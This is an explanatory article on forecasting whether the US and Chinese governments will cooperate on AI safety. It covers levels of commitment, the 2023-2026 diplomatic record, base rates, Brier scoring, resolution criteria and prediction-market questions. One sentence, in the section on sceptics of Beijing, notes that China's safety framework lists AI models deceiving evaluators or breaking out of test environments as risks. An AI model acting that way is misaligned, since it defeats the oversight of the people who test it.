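# Forecasting whether rival states will cooperate on AI safety

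## What is being forecast, and where US-China talks on AI stand

Forecasting whether rival states will cooperate on AI safety means estimating how likely a government is to accept an offer. For example, a forecaster might ask whether China would agree to warn the United States about a serious AI accident, or whether the United States would agree to let Chinese inspectors count the chips in an American data centre. The difficulty is that a government has to decide whether to make an offer before it knows how the rival will answer. If the rival refuses, the government loses negotiating time and political credit at home, and it may have revealed what it fears. If it holds back when the rival would have agreed, it misses a chance to cooperate, which is harder to notice because nobody learns what the answer would have been.

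The United States and China are the main case, since they lead the world in AI. The Standard reported that, before their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts named autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as worries both men shared. Neither government can remove these dangers alone, but the two are also competing for the lead in AI, and analysts in each country doubt the other's intentions. It is therefore unclear whether they will cooperate. The question also needs a definition of "cooperation", which can mean anything from a few hours of talks to inspections of data centers.

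### Five levels of commitment

Cooperation, in the broad sense, is any step that two rival governments agree on to reduce a shared AI risk. It helps to sort such steps by how much each government ties its own hands:

- Talks: officials meet to discuss AI risks and promise nothing beyond meeting. American and Chinese officials did this in Geneva in May 2024.
- A shared statement: both governments endorse the same principle. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
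- An information or alert channel: each side undertakes to tell the other certain things, for example that an AI system has got away from its operators and is attacking foreign networks. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.
- Unverified limits: each side promises not to do some specific thing, and neither can check. A treaty that forbids AI systems to fire a weapon without a human order, with no inspections, would be one. (Checking would be hard in any case, since a satellite can photograph a missile but not the software inside it.)
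- Verified limits: each side accepts a restriction together with some means for the other to check it. An example would be a cap on the computing power that goes into training any one model, with inspectors or tamper-resistant meters in the data centres.

A single "probability of cooperation" leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. A forecaster could reasonably give a 95% chance of talks and a 2% chance of verified limits for the same year. Governments don't negotiate inspections without talking, so the probability of verified limits by some date shouldn't exceed the probability of talks by that date. The order in which these steps happen is a weaker guide to how useful each one is. An alert channel that works once, in a real emergency, could easily matter more than a formal ban on something neither side wanted to do.

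Acceptance is a government's agreement to a stated offer, and compliance is doing what the agreement requires. The two need separate forecasts, as trade between the US and China shows. By late November 2026, China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of China accepting the farm deal would have been right, but anyone who read that as the chance of China buying the goods would have been misled.

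Compliance is also harder to observe at some levels than at others. It is easy to see whether officials attend talks. An alert channel gets its first real test only when something goes badly wrong and a government has to report an embarrassing fact to its main rival. If limits are unverified, outsiders may never learn whether a government is keeping to them.

### Official contact from 2023 to December 2026

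Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both governments announced the agreement. Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts published afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no second session.

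On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. It contained no provision for verification and no promise about any particular weapon or computer system.

The two governments held no further session on AI in the two years after Geneva, and The Standard judged that little further cooperation had followed the nuclear statement. Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. They agreed to a trade truce but reached no agreement on AI safety. At the start of 2026, a forecaster simply extrapolating from this record would have expected no new official talks on AI.

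The presidents met in Beijing in May 2026 and ended the halt in talks. The following week, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence." US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said on American television that the countries would start talking and would set up a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo's quoted remarks confirm the dialogue but don't mention a protocol. The Beijing meeting therefore counts as talks, since both governments have publicly confirmed that much.

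In New York on 20 September, after a weekend of meetings with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had made a more specific offer, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The headline attributes the proposal to both countries, but Bessent attributed it only to the United States. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua acknowledged that the two sides had discussed AI but gave no specifics, in a report China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). For the next few days, forecasters had a stated US offer and no public answer to it.

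China accepted that same week, at the Washington summit. The White House announced the agreement late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026." *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

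The September channel is the highest level of commitment on AI that both governments have confirmed, but it still has few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump's public statements that week gave little sign of an agreement. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China thought the same, while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control."

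Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. US officials now use "super intelligence," or SI, to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the older term. The American "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese "AI Dialogue" are therefore the same body, and an American promise about SI covers ordinary present-day systems. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new word, but the State Council went on writing "AI," and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one government can report an agreement that the other's own text doesn't support.

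In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A regular exchange of testing methods would count as an information channel, but in November it was still an American expectation.

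Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), whose report does not mention military uses. In the Chinese readout, both sides also committed to greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails." WGCU's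 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

A cautious forecaster would classify this as a shared statement at most, with only one government's account supporting the military part. As Bessent describes it, the military understanding looks like an unverified limit, since it rules out a specific kind of act and provides no check. But the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation. The two presidents did issue a joint text in Shenzhen with Vladimir Putin of Russia, and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S.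 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives its four points in full. They cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, but they don't mention AI or repeat the 2024 sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

The United States' willingness to cooperate is also uncertain, and has been at least as hard to predict from outside as China's. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, saying the United States might lose its lead, but eight weeks later he announced joint ones. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

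It is unclear whether the exchange promised in September for November took place. Public reporting up to 5 December does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. Officials may also have held a separate session quietly, or there may have been no exchange.

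Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AsiaOne listed mostly trade issues as unfinished business for Miami: tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

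### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, and those past cases are called the reference class. In-person meetings between the US and Chinese presidents since November 2023 form a small reference class for a forecast about Miami.

| Meeting | New step on AI | Level of commitment | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks | Talks | Both governments |
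| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Shared statement | Both governments |
| Busan, October 2025 | None | None | Not applicable |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Intergovernmental dialogue | Talks | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Alert channel | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Shared statement at most | United States only |

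Four of the six meetings produced a new step that both governments confirmed, a base rate of 67%. Counting Shenzhen on the basis of Bessent's statement raises it to five of six, or 83%. If the event is "an alert channel or anything stronger," the rate is one in six, about 17%. For limits of either kind it is zero, or one in six if the Shenzhen understanding counts as an unverified limit. The same six meetings therefore give a base rate from 0% to 83%, depending on the definition of the event.

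That none of the six meetings produced limits doesn't justify a forecast of 0%. If each meeting had an independent 10% chance of producing limits, all six would fail to do so about 53% of the time (0.9^6). The six meetings also carry less information than six unrelated cases would, because three of them involve the same two presidents within seven months.

The choice of reference class can matter even more. Someone in April 2026 who counted calendar months since Geneva would have found 23 full months without an official session on AI, and concluded that a new dialogue was very unlikely to begin in May. If they had counted presidential summits instead, they would have found that two of the last three had produced something on AI, and that another summit was coming. There is no formula for choosing the right class. A narrow class contains very few cases, though they closely resemble the present,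 while a broad one, such as all arms-control offers between great powers, contains many cases that resemble it less. Forecasters usually compromise by taking base rates from several classes, checking how much they differ, and then adjusting for the specifics of the current case.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. A single forecast can't show calibration. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten.

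The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a number on accuracy. For each forecast, take the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. Then average over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability in forecast $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong direction every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so it's worth checking which version a study uses before comparing numbers.)

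Suppose a sceptical analyst gave China a 10% chance of accepting the alert channel, and another analyst gave it 60%. China accepted, so the sceptic scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the other analyst scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had China refused, the sceptic would have scored 0.01 and the other 0.36. Squaring penalises confident errors heavily. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so an analyst with a higher average would have done better by always answering 50%.

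The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose the true chance of acceptance is 30%. A forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, the best any forecast can achieve. Lowering the forecast to 10% to look tough-minded gives 0.25, and raising it to 60% gives 0.30.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being very useful. Suppose a rival accepts three of ten offers. A forecaster who gives every offer a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which offers to make. A second forecaster gives a 60% chance to five offers, including the three the rival accepts, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, because the forecasts separate promising offers from hopeless ones. That separation is most of the forecasts' value to a government choosing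 among possible offers.

This arithmetic assumes that people agree on whether the event happened, but in the case of Shenzhen they could easily disagree. Suppose an analyst had given a 20% chance, early in November, that the two presidents would agree to limit military AI. The analyst scores 0.64 if Bessent's account on television is enough to count as an agreement, but 0.04 if a text from both governments is required. Forecasting platforms that host questions on a US-China AI treaty try to avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria, which state beforehand what will count.

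## Writing a question that can be scored

Nobody can score an answer to "Will China cooperate on AI safety?" because the question has no resolution criteria. Suppose that in August 2026 one analyst had answered 80% and another 10%. After the Washington summit in September, the first could point to the new incident channel, and the second could reply that China had accepted no limit on any AI system. Both would be right about the facts, so neither would learn whether their forecast had been good.

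### Rewriting the question

A better version names both parties. "China" could mean the central government, a Chinese AI company, or a professor at a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from two countries). The question also needs to name the US government, since it might be the one that backs out. The question then becomes "Will the US and Chinese governments cooperate on AI safety?"

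The question then has to define "cooperate" as an observable act, such as agreeing to notify each other of AI incidents. That still leaves the level of commitment open. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to create a channel for such incidents. Two months later, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* still listed establishing a direct alert channel among the aims of the coming talks in Shenzhen. The question should specify either an agreement to create a channel or a channel that officials can use, because the two could come years apart.

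The deadline needs a time zone. The White House published its September fact sheet late on a Friday, when it was already Saturday in Beijing. A question that closed on "25 September" could have resolved either way, depending on which time zone its author meant.

The question writer also has to name the source that will be used to resolve the question, and to define words like "agreement" rather than leave them to that source. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes Biden and Xi as having "jointly agreed" in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats the same statement as a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement. A question on whether the two countries would reach "an agreement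 on AI" in 2024 would therefore resolve Yes based on the Sandia report and No based on the Brookings one.

That leaves partial and one-sided announcements, which are common. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that when China's foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue on 19 May 2026, the White House had not formally done so. Bessent had estimated that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing had not confirmed this, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In November, an American official announced an understanding on military AI, but the Chinese government did not.

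A version that covers all of this might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027 (UTC), will the US and Chinese governments each publish a text committing it to notify the other of at least one defined type of AI incident? The texts may differ in wording but must name the same type of incident. The US text must appear on the website of the White House, State Department or Treasury, and the Chinese text on that of the State Council or foreign ministry. Interviews and agreements to negotiate such a commitment later don't count. If only one government publishes by the deadline, the question resolves No.

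This question is much narrower than what most people want to know. For example, it would resolve No if the two militaries quietly agreed to warn each other. The usual remedy is to ask several questions, perhaps one for each level of commitment, rather than loosen the wording of one.

### What the forecasting platforms asked

Three platforms have hosted questions on US-China cooperation. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. It opened *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* in March 2024, and also hosts a nearly identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, on whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a share's price can serve as a probability. Its *Trump-Xi Summit* included a market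 on whether Trump would announce an AI safety channel. Manifold works similarly but uses play money, and hosts *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* ("Track 1" means official talks).

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Participation | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | 22 forecasters | 16% (2025) | Open; the part for 2025 resolved No |
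| Metaculus | Both countries have signed such a treaty | 2030 | 26 forecasters | 26% (2025) | Open |
| Metaculus | Agreement to limit frontier AI development | 2029 | 144 forecasters | 9% (June 2026) | Open |
| Polymarket | Trump administration announces an AI safety channel | 22 May 2026 | $11,807 traded | 8% (18 May 2026) | Apparently Yes |
| Manifold | Joint commitment to a shared safety benchmark | End of 2027 | No traders | 25% (April 2026) | Open |

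The two treaty questions look almost the same, and their numbers are easy to compare carelessly. The "party to" question exists under two identifiers, so it can be mistaken for two separate questions. For 2030, Metaculus showed it at 20% in October 2024 and 19% in July 2025, and the figure was 17% about a month later. The "signed by" question stood at 35% in January 2025. Comparing that 35% with the later 17% gives a gap of 18 points, but the gap is only 10 points in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists both questions at the same moment.

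Wording can explain a good part of those 10 points. Governments usually sign a treaty before they ratify it and become party to it, and ratification in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. For that treaty, a "signed by" question would resolve Yes and a "party to" question would resolve No, so "signed by" should have the higher probability. The deadlines are probably the same, although one title uses "in the following years" and the other uses "before the following years". Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the "party to" question on 1 January 2025, so "2025" evidently meant the start of the year.

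It is hard to say more than that because so few people made forecasts. Metaculus displays roughly the median forecast. The "signed by" question had 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 by the time the forecast had fallen to 26%. If seven newcomers all gave very low probabilities, the median would move from the tenth-lowest of the original 19 forecasts to between the sixth and seventh, without any of the 19 changing their minds. The fall from 35% to 26% may therefore reflect the change in forecasters as much as anything that happened between Washington and Beijing. The gap between the two questions may likewise reflect differences in who answered them, unless the same people answered both.

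The question on limiting frontier AI has more forecasters than the treaty questions, but its 9% estimates a different event. Its deadline is a year earlier, it requires limits where the treaty questions also allow monitoring, and it accepts agreements that aren't treaties. The incident channel of September 2026 appears to satisfy none of the three Metaculus questions, because it is neither a treaty nor a limit on development. A low probability on any of them therefore didn't imply that China would refuse the channel.

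Polymarket's question had the opposite problem, because it was easier to satisfy than its name suggests. The market opened on 11 May 2026, two days before Trump's visit to China began. Under its rules, a "communication channel, dialogue, or alternative formal communication mechanism" on AI risk or governance was enough, so a Yes required only talks, the lowest of the five levels of commitment. The announcement had to come from Trump or his administration, but China did not formally have to agree. By contrast, Polymarket's *US x China tariff agreement by December 31?* is about "a publicly announced mutual agreement", so it does require China's consent.

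The price moved a lot on very little money. On 13 May, Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* had the AI channel at 47%, with $151 traded. Struct, a site that displays individual trades, recorded seven traders and $72 of volume that day. It also showed the Yes price falling from 65 to 38 cents within about three hours. Most of that fall came from a single trade in which two people staked a total of about $20.

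Trading then picked up, but the price went the wrong way. On 14 May Bessent announced on CNBC that the two countries would begin talks on AI guardrails, as Semafor reported. Four days later the market stood at 8%. By 24 May, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, which tracks prediction markets, had it at 100 cents, which suggests that it settled as Yes. (That isn't a settlement notice, and Orrery also listed one dispute or pending decision somewhere among the summit's seven markets.)

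The most likely explanation for the 8% price, after a cabinet member had announced talks on television, is that the rules exclude "negotiations, expressions of openness, or other non-definitive statements." Traders could believe that talks were coming and still doubt that anything so far counted as a definitive announcement, or that a formal one would arrive within four days. If so, the price was largely a forecast of how Polymarket would interpret its own rules, and an official who read it as the probability of talks would have been badly misled.

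Manifold's benchmark question, which an automated system generated from a research paper in April 2026, has the most careful criteria of the group. It also has the least informative price, because nobody had traded on it and the 25% is only a starting value. The rationale published with the question gives 7%. The question resolves Yes only if both governments commit to a single named framework for testing AI models, or to building one whose technical details they specify. Recognising each other's separate standards doesn't count. Near-identical statements released within 24 hours of each other count as a joint statement. The two September texts might well have met that test, but they didn't commit anyone to a benchmark.

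Even these criteria have a gap. Cabinet-level officials must endorse the document, and the examples are the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce, the National Security Advisor and three Chinese counterparts. The list omits Bessent and He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue. A sensible judge would probably accept their signatures, but the author wrote the rule before anyone knew which ministries would lead.

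Long criteria also don't help if they define the wrong thing. Another Manifold question, on the two countries' relations in AI, resolves Yes if the US lifts its chip controls or if major American and Chinese organisations jointly develop a frontier model. It could still resolve No even if the two governments agreed on inspections of every large data centre.

### One statement under six rules

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a good test of scoring criteria because the two governments' accounts only partly match. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Bessent announcing an agreement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's own call for human control of AI, and uses the phrase "the two sides agreed"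 for an action plan on relations in general.

The fuller Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), has the same pattern. In it, Trump calls for more cooperation on "superintelligence". The Straits Times reported this as a commitment by both sides.

| Rule for a Yes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cabinet member of either government announces an agreement on military AI | Yes | Bessent did so on 20 November |
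| Credible news organisations report such an agreement | Disputable | They did, but on Bessent's word |
| Both governments publicly favour human control of AI | Yes | Xi and Bessent each did |
| Both governments confirm an agreement on military AI | No | The Chinese accounts don't mention one |
| The governments issue a joint text, or matching texts, on military AI | No | No such text appeared |
| The governments define which operations need a human decision | No | Nobody has defined "major" |

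The rule about news reports is the riskiest, since platforms often use one as a fallback. The Straits Times carried Reuters' story, Mint carried Bloomberg's, and VOA opened its report by stating the agreement as fact before attributing it to Bessent. All three stories rest on one television interview, though together they could look like a consensus of credible reporting. Manifold's fallback for its benchmark question is safer because it requires the news agencies to confirm that a joint document exists.

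Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" is easier to classify. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying he and Xi are "going to do" them, which counts as a No under any rule that excludes agreements to negotiate.

The most useful evidence that a government has accepted an offer is confirmation from that government. If the question is whether China will accept an American offer, the May announcement by China's foreign ministry is enough, even without a White House statement, but Bessent's November interview is not. The question could instead resolve Yes unless Beijing denies an American claim of acceptance within, say, two weeks. That rule would count understandings that a government prefers not to publish, but it could also produce a Yes when an official overstates what the other side agreed to.

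### An early attempt, and what it left out

In 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and Metaculus tried to use forecasting to estimate how likely confidence-building measures were to succeed, beginning with the United States and China (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*). Such measures are steps, like notifications or hotlines, that make accidental escalation less likely. The forecasters came from Metaculus's professional team, drawn from the top 2% of the site's users by track record.

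They gave a 27% chance that China would take military action causing at least five deaths in contested territory before 2028, and a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces. They put the chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 at 8%, and of China abandoning its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first at 5%. They expected China's share of the world's high-impact AI papers to rise from about 24% in 2021 to 30% in 2027. Their median dates for the first deployment of armed uncrewed naval vehicles were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China.

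The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks in nuclear command systems by 2028, yet their published probabilities were 15% for China and 20% for the United States. The question required public evidence of the adoption by 2038, and they expected China to be better at keeping it secret. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adoption and a 35% chance that the public would find out, which multiplies to 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 10%. Someone who saw only the final figures would conclude that China was more cautious. Questions about whether a rival is complying with an unverified limit have the same defect, and the bias can easily be larger than any real difference between the countries.

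The project's forecasters also debated at length how to treat a past case, the 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, because public information didn't establish where it took place or whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. The resolution criteria affected which past cases counted toward the base rate, as well as how the question would resolve.

The published questions covered dangers that might make confidence-building measures desirable, but despite the stated aim, none was about whether China would accept such a measure. An American official deciding whether to propose a hotline would have learned something about the risk of a clash at sea, but not about how Beijing would respond.

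### Conditional questions

That official needs a conditional question: if Washington offers a hotline, will Beijing accept? Forecasters answer assuming Washington makes the offer. If it doesn't, the platform annuls the question and scores nobody.

Metaculus has run conditional questions in pairs, one for each way the condition could turn out. In one pair, 11 forecasters estimated the chance of a US-China AI treaty depending on whether the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. They gave 1% if it did and 5% if it didn't. The condition came true, so Metaculus resolved the first question as No and annulled the second, which means the 5% can't be scored. In another pair, 12 forecasters estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing power before 2026. It didn't, so Metaculus annulled the question that assumed restrictions.

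One question in each pair is always voided. A lone question that depends on an offer will usually be void, because most possible offers are never made. If each offer has a 10% chance of being made, a researcher who wants 20 scored forecasts needs to write about 200 questions. Forecasters also have little reason to spend an afternoon on a question that will probably be void.

The condition also needs its own resolution criteria. Accounts in September differed over whether the incident-notification proposal was joint or American, so if the condition were "if Washington offers", whether the question counted could depend on which account the resolver accepted. Separate deadlines for the offer and the answer also help, for example an offer by 31 March and acceptance within 90 days of the offer.

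Question writers can avoid annulment by asking two questions that will always resolve: will Washington make the offer by a given date, and will Washington make it and Beijing accept it? Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that Beijing accepts if the offer is made. If the forecasts are 20% and 8%, that chance is 40%. But the division magnifies small errors. If the second forecast were 6% or 10% instead, the result would be 30% or 50%.

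Neither method fully answers the official's question, because governments don't make offers at random. Bessent had already met He Lifeng by the time he announced the September proposal, so Washington may have had a fair idea of the reply. Offers are more likely to succeed after such talks, so a forecast of "acceptance, if Washington offers" will tend to be too high for a government considering an offer without them. The condition can be written to reduce this problem, for instance by specifying a public offer with no prior talks on the subject, but such offers are even rarer, which makes the question more likely to be annulled.

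## How analysts argue about Chinese and American willingness

Once the question is written, a forecaster needs reasons to put the probability high or low. The easiest to find are analysts' arguments about what each government wants, but forecasters can easily misuse them. An argument that China will refuse limits on its AI models can sound like an argument that it will refuse an alert channel, and analysts don't always say which they mean.

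### Sceptics of Beijing

The most detailed sceptical case comes from Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and he wrote shortly before the May summit. He argues roughly as follows:

1. China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can catch up.
2. The Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting hold of dangerous models.
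3. American export controls on chips are the main obstacle to catching up, as Chinese companies and officials have said themselves.
4. In Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the export controls.
5. Beijing therefore wants safety talks mainly as a route to American technology, and is extremely unlikely to accept limits that would slow it down.

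He adds that nobody could verify such limits, and that China has long refused substantive arms control. But he doesn't expect China to refuse talks, and says it has wanted a dialogue for years.

The fourth premise rests on a single meeting, in Geneva, because that is the only official AI dialogue McGuire can point to. The facts are largely undisputed. Writing for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander describe the same mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also says that the Chinese delegates wanted the export controls lifted, but he attributes the failure to the two sides expecting different conversations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests a further explanation, that neither government has an institution that combines the capacity to test models with authority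 over national security and diplomacy. If so, Beijing may have sent diplomats because handling foreign governments was their job. China would probably have sent diplomats whether it was insincere or just badly organised, so the makeup of its delegation does little to show which was true.

The second premise has also weakened since 2024. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. China's latest AI safety framework, which is only guidance, lists models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves among its risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites figures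 from the research group Concordia AI showing that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. This is decent evidence that Chinese experts and officials recognise the risks, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit proposed by Washington, since a government can take a danger seriously and still prefer to handle it alone.

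Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, complains in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that Beijing used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. This is probably true, but former American officials recommend talks for the same reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who wants dialogue so that Washington can see where China is going and understand its vulnerabilities. If both governments want to learn about each other, talks are more likely, but a forecaster can infer little from this about cooperation beyond talks.

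Hart also offers a test, which is more useful: the talks are real if China sends technical experts. The results so far are unclear. In July MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. In September the AI discussions took place inside economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily, with Bessent and He Lifeng in charge. Neither man is an AI expert, so if the test counts against China it counts against the United States too. (Their teams may have included some experts.)

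### The lead, trust and verification

Others share McGuire's view that China won't accept limits while it is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* quotes Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The article traces some of this wariness to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century.

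Analysts disagree about what would persuade China to accept limits on its AI. McGuire wants tighter export controls to stretch the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He thinks Beijing would then be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest ones on the United States. Salib also wants Washington to be ready to use threats to push China towards a mutual deal. But if Zhao is right, a wider lead could make Chinese strategists more suspicious of whatever Washington proposed. A forecaster who expects the American lead to grow therefore can't tell from China's lag alone whether to raise or lower the chance that China accepts a deal.

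It's also unclear how large the lead is. In June, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September, Trump told reporters that it was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, CBS News reported. Chinese analysts emphasise how small it looks on some measures. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March. If Chinese leaders believe that figure, they have little reason to accept limits on McGuire's own theory.

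David Sacks makes a simpler argument against a deal than McGuire does. He argues that a promise to slow down is worth having only if the other side can be trusted or its conduct can be checked. He said on Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He therefore thinks the United States would be foolish to hold back, and he said that China had already rejected slowing down.

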